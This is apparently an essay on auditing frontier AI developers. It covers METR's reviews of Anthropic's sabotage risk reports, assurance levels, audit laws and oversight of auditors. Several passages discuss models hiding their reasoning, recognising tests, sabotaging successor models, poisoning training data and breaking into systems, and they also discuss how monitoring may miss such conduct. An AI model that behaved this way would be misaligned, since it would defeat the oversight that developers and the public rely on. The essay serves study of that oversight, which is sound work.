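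Nobody knows what share of problems a whole AI audit detects. Evaluators can estimate the detection rate of individual methods by testing them on known problems. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors this way, using models trained to misbehave or previously identified incidents.

A search for incidents can miss some, as Anthropic found when it looked for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a July scan found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic noticed the missed transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found all four known incidents again and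 nothing else as severe.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A method that catches only 47 per cent of incidents would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all four. The incidents were also similar, all occurring in tests built by the same outside partner, so they provide little evidence about whether the search would detect a different kind of misbehaviour. The fourth incident suggests a benefit that the calculation leaves out, which is that an outside audit can prompt a company to recheck its own work. Preparing for an outsider made Anthropic look again, and it discovered the missing transcripts before METR had examined them.

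### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence their work can support, and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for doing so. A level describes the strength of the audit, not the safety of the company, so an audit with a high AAL could conclude, with good reason, that a company is dangerous.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access and scope | Feasible now? |
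|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides | Some non-public information; mainly one system | Yes, at the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Fewer of the company's statements | More non-public information; risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, though it can't fully exclude deception | Deeper access to systems and internal processes | No |
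| AAL-4 | Not the company's honesty, because the auditor can rule out significant deception | Enough access to check everything important independently | No |

Suppose a developer claims that it never rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning. At AAL-1, an auditor might rely on the developer's written answer. At AAL-2, the auditor might compare that answer with training records and interview the engineers. At AAL-3, the auditor would probably have to select and extract the records without the developer's help. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to establish that nobody had forged those records or concealed another training run.

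Higher levels require more time as well as more access. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic, which Brundage and colleagues count as an early AAL-1 audit, took about ten weeks, and a small METR team later needed eleven weeks to study only the speed of Anthropic's research. An AAL-2 audit of all the important risks at a company that size could easily take a larger team many months.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. They consider the two highest levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and early trials. For now, no audit can rule out that a determined company deceived the auditor. A weaker audit can still catch honest mistakes and careless exaggeration, which are probably more common than elaborate fraud. But governments that wanted to rely on audits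 to enforce a treaty, for example, would have to worry about deliberate deception.

### Why conclusions should expire

An accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models, software and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They would combine periodic deep reviews of slow-changing things such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of fast-changing things such as a system's settings.

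The psychologists' finding about the teenagers' homework assistant could lapse when the developer replaces the model, loosens a filter or adds a memory of earlier conversations. It could also lapse after a year even if the product stays the same, because teenagers' slang changes.

Conditions on an audit finding work only if someone outside the company can tell when the company has broken them. If a developer changes a filter without telling anyone, the expired finding stays in circulation. The contract could require the developer to report changes or to give the auditor an automated feed of the relevant settings. But if every small update cancelled a finding, developers would either pay for constant audits or delay useful repairs, so auditors have to decide in advance which changes are large enough to cancel a finding.

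### METR's pilot review of 2025

METR reached almost the same conclusion about Anthropic in two reviews, but with very different degrees of support. The earlier review concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of these models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was very low, but not fully negligible.

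METR agreed that the risk was low. Its reviewers read the unredacted report, an internal review by another Anthropic team, and sample data from the company's alignment tests, and asked for further evidence on five subjects. They found nothing serious enough to overturn the conclusion, but the published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

Two of the significant issues concerned things a model might do without writing them down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that concealing a bad motive or recognising a test might not be complex, and that training could make either one almost automatic. The alignment tests, which much of the argument depended on, might therefore be less informative than Anthropic believed. The remaining issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some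 kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning a later model's training data.

To make clear what it was taking on trust, METR also listed the assumptions its assessment depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. METR assumed, for example, that Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability, that Anthropic knew of no reason the model's reasoning text would look misleadingly innocent, and that METR had enough access to bring out the model's full ability.

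Anthropic first indicated that its training had put only negligible pressure on the model's reasoning text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but an auditor who simply accepted it would have repeated a mistake.

METR then wanted to put the same questions to employees who had not seen the company's answers. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies. If a third of the well-informed employees would have contradicted an answer, one interview would have a 67 per cent chance of missing the problem, and five would have a 13 per cent chance. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power over earlier models.

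### METR's review of October 2026

The October 2026 review covered more capable models and used less evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. They did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic had announced a few days earlier.

The evaluators' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

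In the calculation for clean reports, doubting the methods means assuming a low detection rate. If Anthropic's tests would have given much the same results at a higher level of risk, those results should change a reader's mind only slightly. METR's agreement would then be based mostly on what it already believed about the models' abilities.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledges among its limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and test awareness more common, than the company thinks. If a model had a severe misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere and that nobody had noticed, the report claims only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

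Arguing from a model's limited ability is reasonable, because a model that can't carry out a complicated plan won't succeed at one, whatever its goals. But the argument weakens as models improve, and developers spend billions of dollars improving them. In 2025 Anthropic could point out that Opus 4 often made clear mistakes on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. By May 2026, METR's corrected estimate for GPT-5.4 was about six hours. The two figures come from different companies and different measures, so they don't give an exact rate of progress, but they show how quickly an assumption of limited ability can become outdated.

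The October review covered models as of 15 July, so its conclusion was already 14 weeks old when it was published. It would be useful to specify a model ability that would make the conclusion expire. For instance, the conclusion could lapse once any internal model can plan and carry out a week's work without help, because the main reason for believing it would no longer hold.

In 2025, METR thought Anthropic's evidence mostly supported its conclusion that the risk was low, but in October 2026 it agreed with the conclusion despite the evidence. METR (2026) had similarly distinguished in May between Anthropic's conclusion about automated research and the argument for it. The headline "Outside experts agree the risk is low" would be accurate for both the 2025 and October 2026 reviews, but it would omit the more important finding of the second.

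### Access and evidence

The October review had little access, but embedding evaluators in companies would not necessarily solve the problem. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title, and discusses how to make sure the results are useful now that leading companies have promised to let evaluators in.

Access to a company is different from evidence about it. An evaluator with a building pass and a company laptop can gather evidence, but has none until they have the result of a test the company could have failed. Suppose six evaluators spend four months inside a developer, read hundreds of documents and report that they saw nothing alarming. If nobody decided beforehand what would count as alarming, readers can't tell whether the company is safe or the evaluators didn't know what to look for. Cotra gives a similar reason for thinking it too early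 to concentrate on verification.

Access can still make a large difference to what an evaluator can conclude. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the depth of access in its assessment of four companies let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR wrote this for its supporters, so it had a reason to emphasise the achievement. But the October review offers some support, because the withheld examples worsened METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring. Access to evidence that can lower an evaluator's opinion of a company is worth much more than a presentation curated by that company.

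### False comfort

A weak audit can do harm if people treat it as a strong one. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the same evaluations serve as marketing, governance tools and evidence for or against regulation, and that companies selling AI help design and promote them. A sales team has little reason to mention that a favorable audit covered only one system, relied on the company's unverified answers or has expired.

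An audit may also lead people to drop other precautions. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 developers have a serious flaw. If their own careful testing would normally catch 70 per cent of these flaws, six would remain. Adding an independent audit that catches 60 per cent of flaws would leave only two or three. But if the developers stopped their own testing because the auditors now handle it, eight would remain, and the public would be less safe than without the audit.

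An accurate report can also mislead if the audit examined the wrong thing. Apollo Research uses the attack on Hugging Face as an argument against testing only finished models. In that case, an evaluator could have correctly given OpenAI's released model a clean report, while the danger was in how the company ran its internal tests.

Popular measures also tend to become less informative. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, apply to AI an old lesson from monetary policy, that people judged by a metric pursue the metric instead of what it was supposed to track. AI makes this harder to avoid because models can detect an evaluation and infer its purpose. Assurance levels could also become less informative if companies competed to obtain the label as cheaply as possible. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, and want auditors to protect their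 criteria against gaming.

Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that ignoring imperfect evaluations is as much a failure as trusting them, because people then fall back on whatever they already believed about AI. A clean report that lowers the estimated chance of a serious flaw from 20 to 9 per cent is valuable, but whether 9 per cent is low enough depends on what the flaw could do. Most schools would accept a 9 per cent chance that a homework assistant sometimes refuses harmless questions in dialect, but few people would accept the same chance of a serious flaw in monitors that are supposed to stop a model from sabotaging its successor.

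## When the law requires an audit and who checks the auditors

Almost every outside assessment of a frontier model so far has depended on the developer's consent. Governments have started to make rules about such work, but a company can satisfy some of them without letting anybody in. The rules are of four kinds:

- A pledge is a public promise to use outside auditors or evaluators. A company that breaks it faces criticism but no legal penalty.
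- A disclosure duty makes a company state whether outsiders assessed its model. The company may truthfully answer that none did.
- An audit duty makes a company bring in an outsider.
- An inspection power lets a regulator examine a model, or send its own experts, whether or not the company has hired an auditor.

A developer that releases a powerful model without outside testing breaks its word if it had pledged to use outside testers. If the law requires an audit, the developer has also broken the law. If the law requires only disclosure, the developer complies as long as it admits that no outsider tested the model. If the regulator has only the power to inspect, the release is legal, but the regulator could demand access the next day.

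### Promises in Washington and Paris

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The six companies already followed several of these practices, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

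The Accord is a pledge that President Trump called "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In 2023, seven companies made a similar pledge to the Biden White House, committing to security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology.

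In their new pledge, made on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" hold the board committee's review by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledge sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before the auditor had tested anything. If the auditor started right away, it would also begin a month before the minimum standards were due.

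Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, identifies a bigger gap, which is that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and one could hire the firm that designed its controls. METR's review of a risk report and an accounting firm's check of written procedures could both count, although they assess different things. Desai is right about the gap, although she runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications.

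The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is even looser. The Next Web reported that its signers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines. A company could hardly break that promise, because it can always argue that testing wasn't appropriate. Google and Meta signed the Accord but not the Paris Call.

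### California and New York

California has twice come close to requiring audits of frontier developers. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year. A draft of its successor, SB 53, would have required annual audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Newsom signed it in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

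The Act still requires disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much third-party evaluators took part in assessing those risks.

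A developer could write "none" and comply. The duty still has some value, because the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that described an expert's afternoon with a chatbot as extensive independent testing would be taking a legal risk. If a company redacts a document that the California law requires it to publish, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. METR's agreement with Anthropic has a similar safeguard, but the evaluator describes what is missing instead of the developer.

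New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have required an independent audit every year. Legislators dropped this requirement before passing the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. The amended Act applies from January 2027. Like California's law, it doesn't require an audit, but it is stricter in some respects. For example, it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report most serious safety incidents.

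### The European Code of Practice

European rules go further, but they require outside evaluators only for companies that sign a voluntary code. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, but doesn't require an outsider to do it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds that requirement for its signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may follow the Code or show that they comply with the Act in another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

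Under that chapter, qualified independent evaluators must assess a signatory's model for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the kinds of access that may be adequate for this, including access to the model's activations, gradients and chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Most outside evaluators have received much less access than this.

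Under one of the Code's two exceptions, a signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply, which depends partly on comparable benchmark results, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This makes sense for a slightly smaller version of a model that outsiders have just examined, since repeating the work would waste the time of scarce experts. It makes less sense when the developer has changed the training, because two models can get the same score on a biology test and still differ in how readily they deceive their users.

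The other exception applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts. Without it, a developer might have to hold back a model because every specialist was busy. But finding an evaluator depends partly on the terms offered. A company that offers five days of access and demands a veto over the report may well get no suitable applicants. The regulator therefore has to look at what the company offered as well as how long it searched.

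The Code's purpose also limits its scope. According to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the safety chapter is relevant only to providers of models, not AI systems. It requires outside evaluations of a model, not an audit of the whole company. An evaluator could meet this requirement without asking whether staff read the alerts they receive from the company's monitors.

### The Commission's power to look for itself

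Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, without relying on an evaluator the developer chose. Its *Article 92* page gives two grounds for this. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

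The Act left the details to a later regulation. The European Commission consulted on a draft and adopted the final text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, on 20 July 2026. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission can request the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* shows that weights, source code and hosting infrastructure were already in the draft, so the Commission kept them through the consultation. This access is close to what Sam Altman promised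 evaluators in September, but here the developer can't limit it to one part of one model's training.

The Commission may also tell a developer to switch off logs that would record what the inspectors do. Otherwise the developer could learn the test questions, or work out which weakness the inspectors suspected and repair only that one. But after an accident like the one in the British institute's cyber test, those logs could help investigators establish what the model had done. The regulation allows logs to be switched off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

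The regulation lists technical forms of access but doesn't mention interviews. An inspector with access to the weights could study the model thoroughly and still not hear from an engineer who knows that a team skipped a safety check.

Developers that refuse access risk a fine. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the maximum as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds at first sight that the developer has broken the Act.

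The Commission has to consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources when it chooses experts, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. This is a better test than AEF-1's checklist question about simultaneous employment, though the period is much shorter than the four years that *PNAS* asks about. It could be awkward to apply, because METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have agreements with at least one developer and couldn't have done most of their work without them. Contracts aren't an automatic bar under the regulation, but if the Commission treated every access agreement as disqualifying, it would exclude most of the people with relevant experience.

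This power is new, since enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission also needs a reason to use it, whereas a required annual audit takes place even when nobody suspects a problem.

### Catastrophes, bias and everyday harms

Most of these rules concern catastrophic risk. According to Mascellino, the Accord covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, along with models that gain access to technical systems in unintended ways. California's Act sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at about the level of severe harm in OpenAI's framework, though the Act also counts serious injuries. Because the Act too applies to single incidents, it leaves out harms that build up over many separate conversations, such as worse medical advice for speakers of a dialect.

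The EU Code is less clear-cut. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories must pay particular attention to the four categories that OpenAI's framework also uses, from cyber offence to loss of control, but must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. If a developer concludes that large-scale discrimination is one of these, it would need outside evaluators for it. But the developer could also conclude that its model's bias isn't serious enough, and then nobody outside the company would have to test this.

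Most legal duties to audit for everyday harms come from laws that don't specifically address frontier models. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. These services must manage risks including discrimination and serious harm to users' mental well-being. The audit requirement can cover a generative model built into such a service, but not one that a company sells only to hospitals or uses only for its own research.

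| Rule | Kind | What it requires of outsiders' involvement | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Pledge | An external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks, and unintended access to systems |
| Paris Call | Pledge | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Safety and security, without common risk limits |
| California's Act and New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure duty | A statement of how far third parties took part | Catastrophic risk |
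| EU Code of Practice | Evaluation duty for signatories | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Four named risks and any others the developer identifies |
| Article 92 of the EU's AI Act | Inspection power | Access for the Commission or its experts | Systemic risks and breaches of the Act |
| EU's Digital Services Act | Audit duty | A yearly audit of the largest platforms | Illegal content, discrimination, mental health and others |
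| New York City's Local Law 144 | Audit duty | A yearly bias audit | Bias by sex, race and ethnicity in hiring and promotion |

Lawmakers have also dropped audit requirements for everyday harms. An early version of SB 243, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, would have required regular third-party audits. The final version requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to report on it, but not to let an outsider test whether it works. The EU's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk but lets providers carry out the official check themselves.

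A developer that did only what these laws demand could therefore have specialists test its biological safeguards but never have an outsider check how its chatbot treats a suicidal teenager. Lawmakers may have left this gap because victims of ordinary harms can sue under discrimination and consumer law. But that works badly when victims can't see the harm, since an applicant who is denied an interview because of their dialect, for example, will rarely learn the reason.

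### Should an evaluator need a licence?

A law that requires audits must also define whose audits count, which is the problem Desai found in the Accord. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence under the bill, and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

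Other federal proposals differ on who would evaluate AI models. The VET AI Act, which two senators introduced in 2024, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would instead require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy programme for evaluation. Duball described Congress as deadlocked at the end of September 2026, with the president still opposed to federal legislation.

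Without a licensing requirement for auditors, a developer could satisfy the law by hiring a friendly firm with no relevant skill, and readers of the report might not notice, particularly if the developer had redacted the evidence. But whoever issues licences can also withhold them. An administration that disliked an evaluator's findings could deny it a licence on the pretext of faulty paperwork, and a licensing exam written by large accounting firms could exclude a ten-person laboratory that knows more about deception in AI models than they do.

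Congress could reduce both problems by requiring a licence only for audits used to meet the legal duty. A university team could still test a public chatbot for caste bias without a licence. The licensing body would also have to give reasons for refusing a licence, and the evaluator could appeal to a court.

### Who checks the auditors

Accreditation is a milder form of control, because auditors may still work without it. A recognised body checks that an auditor has competent staff, sound procedures and rules against conflicts of interest. Desai wants this combined with independent review of the auditors' work. Parts of such a system already exist for business software. She reports that the American accountants' professional body has worked with the start-up AIUC to combine a standard examination of a company's controls with AIUC's certificate for AI agents, which involves technical retests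 every quarter. These tests may help a bank that wants to buy an agent, but they weren't designed to show whether a developer's strongest unreleased model could sabotage its successor.

Accreditation also assesses an auditor's procedures more than any particular audit. To find out whether an auditor reached the right conclusion, somebody has to look at the evidence again. In 2002, after Enron's collapse, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of public companies. The board registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work, and can fine them or bar them from the profession. In 2023 its inspectors found that in about 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for some part of its opinion. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. The finding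 still shows that an experienced profession can get a lot wrong and that inspectors can discover it.

Evidence from the closest equivalents to generative AI audits also supports checking auditors' work. In Gujarat, a reform that included repeat measurements made pollution auditors more truthful. New York City's Comptroller found many more potential problems in published bias audits than the responsible department had, so oversight is of little use if the overseer barely checks the audits.

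How often an oversight board rechecks audits matters as much as the size of its fines. Suppose an honest but harsh report would cost an evaluator $1.6 million in lost future contracts. If the board rechecks one audit in ten and recognises undue leniency half the time, a lenient evaluator has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. To deter leniency, the fine would have to exceed $32 million, which would bankrupt most evaluators. If the board rechecked every audit, a fine of just over $3.2 million would be enough. A board for AI could realistically do this, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, whereas thousands of companies have their accounts audited. It would be harder to find inspectors who hadn't recently worked for the evaluators or developers they were checking.

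Courts can also put pressure on auditors and developers. If an auditor negligently approves a dangerous system, people harmed by the system might sue the auditor. The threat of a lawsuit would encourage care, but a small non-profit could not pay the damages from a catastrophe and might stop doing audits, or fill its reports with so many disclaimers that nobody could use them. Severe punishment can shrink a profession that is already small. When Arthur Andersen collapsed, the number of large international accounting firms fell from five to four.

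Making developers liable seems more promising, since they control the models and have the money. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company facing liability has a reason to want a thorough audit, because it would rather find a fault than pay for it later, but it may also fear that the report will be used against it in court. Lawmakers could remove that fear by giving audited companies some legal protection. But if the protection depended on a favourable report, developers would look for the most lenient auditor.

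Insurers could demand an audit before they cover a developer, and charge more if the results are bad. Unlike the developer, an insurer loses money if the auditor is too lenient. This should work best for frequent, moderate losses, such as when an agent deletes a customer's files, because insurers can learn from past claims. It works poorly for catastrophes, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion accident from a $100 billion one.

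Governments can also require audits when they buy AI products, without passing a general law. A health service buying a chatbot could insist on an independent test with simulated suicidal and psychotic users, and refuse to buy from a developer that wouldn't publish the results. However, a buyer has influence only over products it might buy, so it can't easily set conditions for a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

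### The case for and against mandatory audits

Supporters of mandatory audits point out that a company can withdraw voluntary access, as Anthropic could by cancelling METR's passes. A company is most likely to break its pledge when a report threatens an important release, which is also when the public most needs the report. A voluntary system also doesn't bind developers that never join, and Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories of the White House Accord.

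Competition strengthens the case for requiring audits by law. If an audit delays one company's release by a month and its rivals release without one, the audited company loses customers. A law that imposes the same delay on every company removes that disadvantage, at least among the companies it covers.

One objection to legally required audits is that companies and auditors will treat them as paperwork. New York City's bias audits support this, but the city's law had no passing score and little enforcement. The city's experience is better evidence against weak mandates than against mandates in general, although legislators who want a compromise often produce weak ones.

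The shortage of auditors is a harder objection to answer. If a law made ten developers undergo a thorough audit each year, and each audit took ten people six months, the audits would require 50 person-years of work annually, more than METR's whole staff of about 35 could do. Firms would rush in to meet the demand, and many would be unqualified. Trump made a similar objection when he said, as Duball reports, that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Supporters can reply that skilled people will train as auditors only if they expect steady demand, and that a law announced two years in advance would create it. Desai adds that a process expensive even for the largest developers could shut out smaller ones, which is a good reason to limit the duty to a few companies at first.

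Laws can also lock in immature methods. A law written in 2023 might have required a fixed set of questions for chatbots, and auditors would still be putting them to agents that work for hours with tools and often recognise a test. Legislators can avoid this by leaving the methods to a standards body that revises them regularly, but that body may have conflicts of interest. Under the Accord, the companies themselves will meet to establish standards and best practices, and they have an interest in choosing standards they already satisfy.

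The objections apply much more strongly to detailed testing rules than to a right of access. Even before the science of alignment matures, a law could let qualified evaluators enter the building, see what the company's own risk staff see, and report publicly what the company refused to show them. It could apply first to the few largest developers and require firm verdicts only on claims that an auditor can already check, such as whether the company's monitors cover every internal agent. It could also include duties on bias and mental health from the start, because usable tests for both already exist. Under such a law, Anthropic could still dispute METR's conclusions, but it could no longer end the assessment by cancelling METR's six passes.
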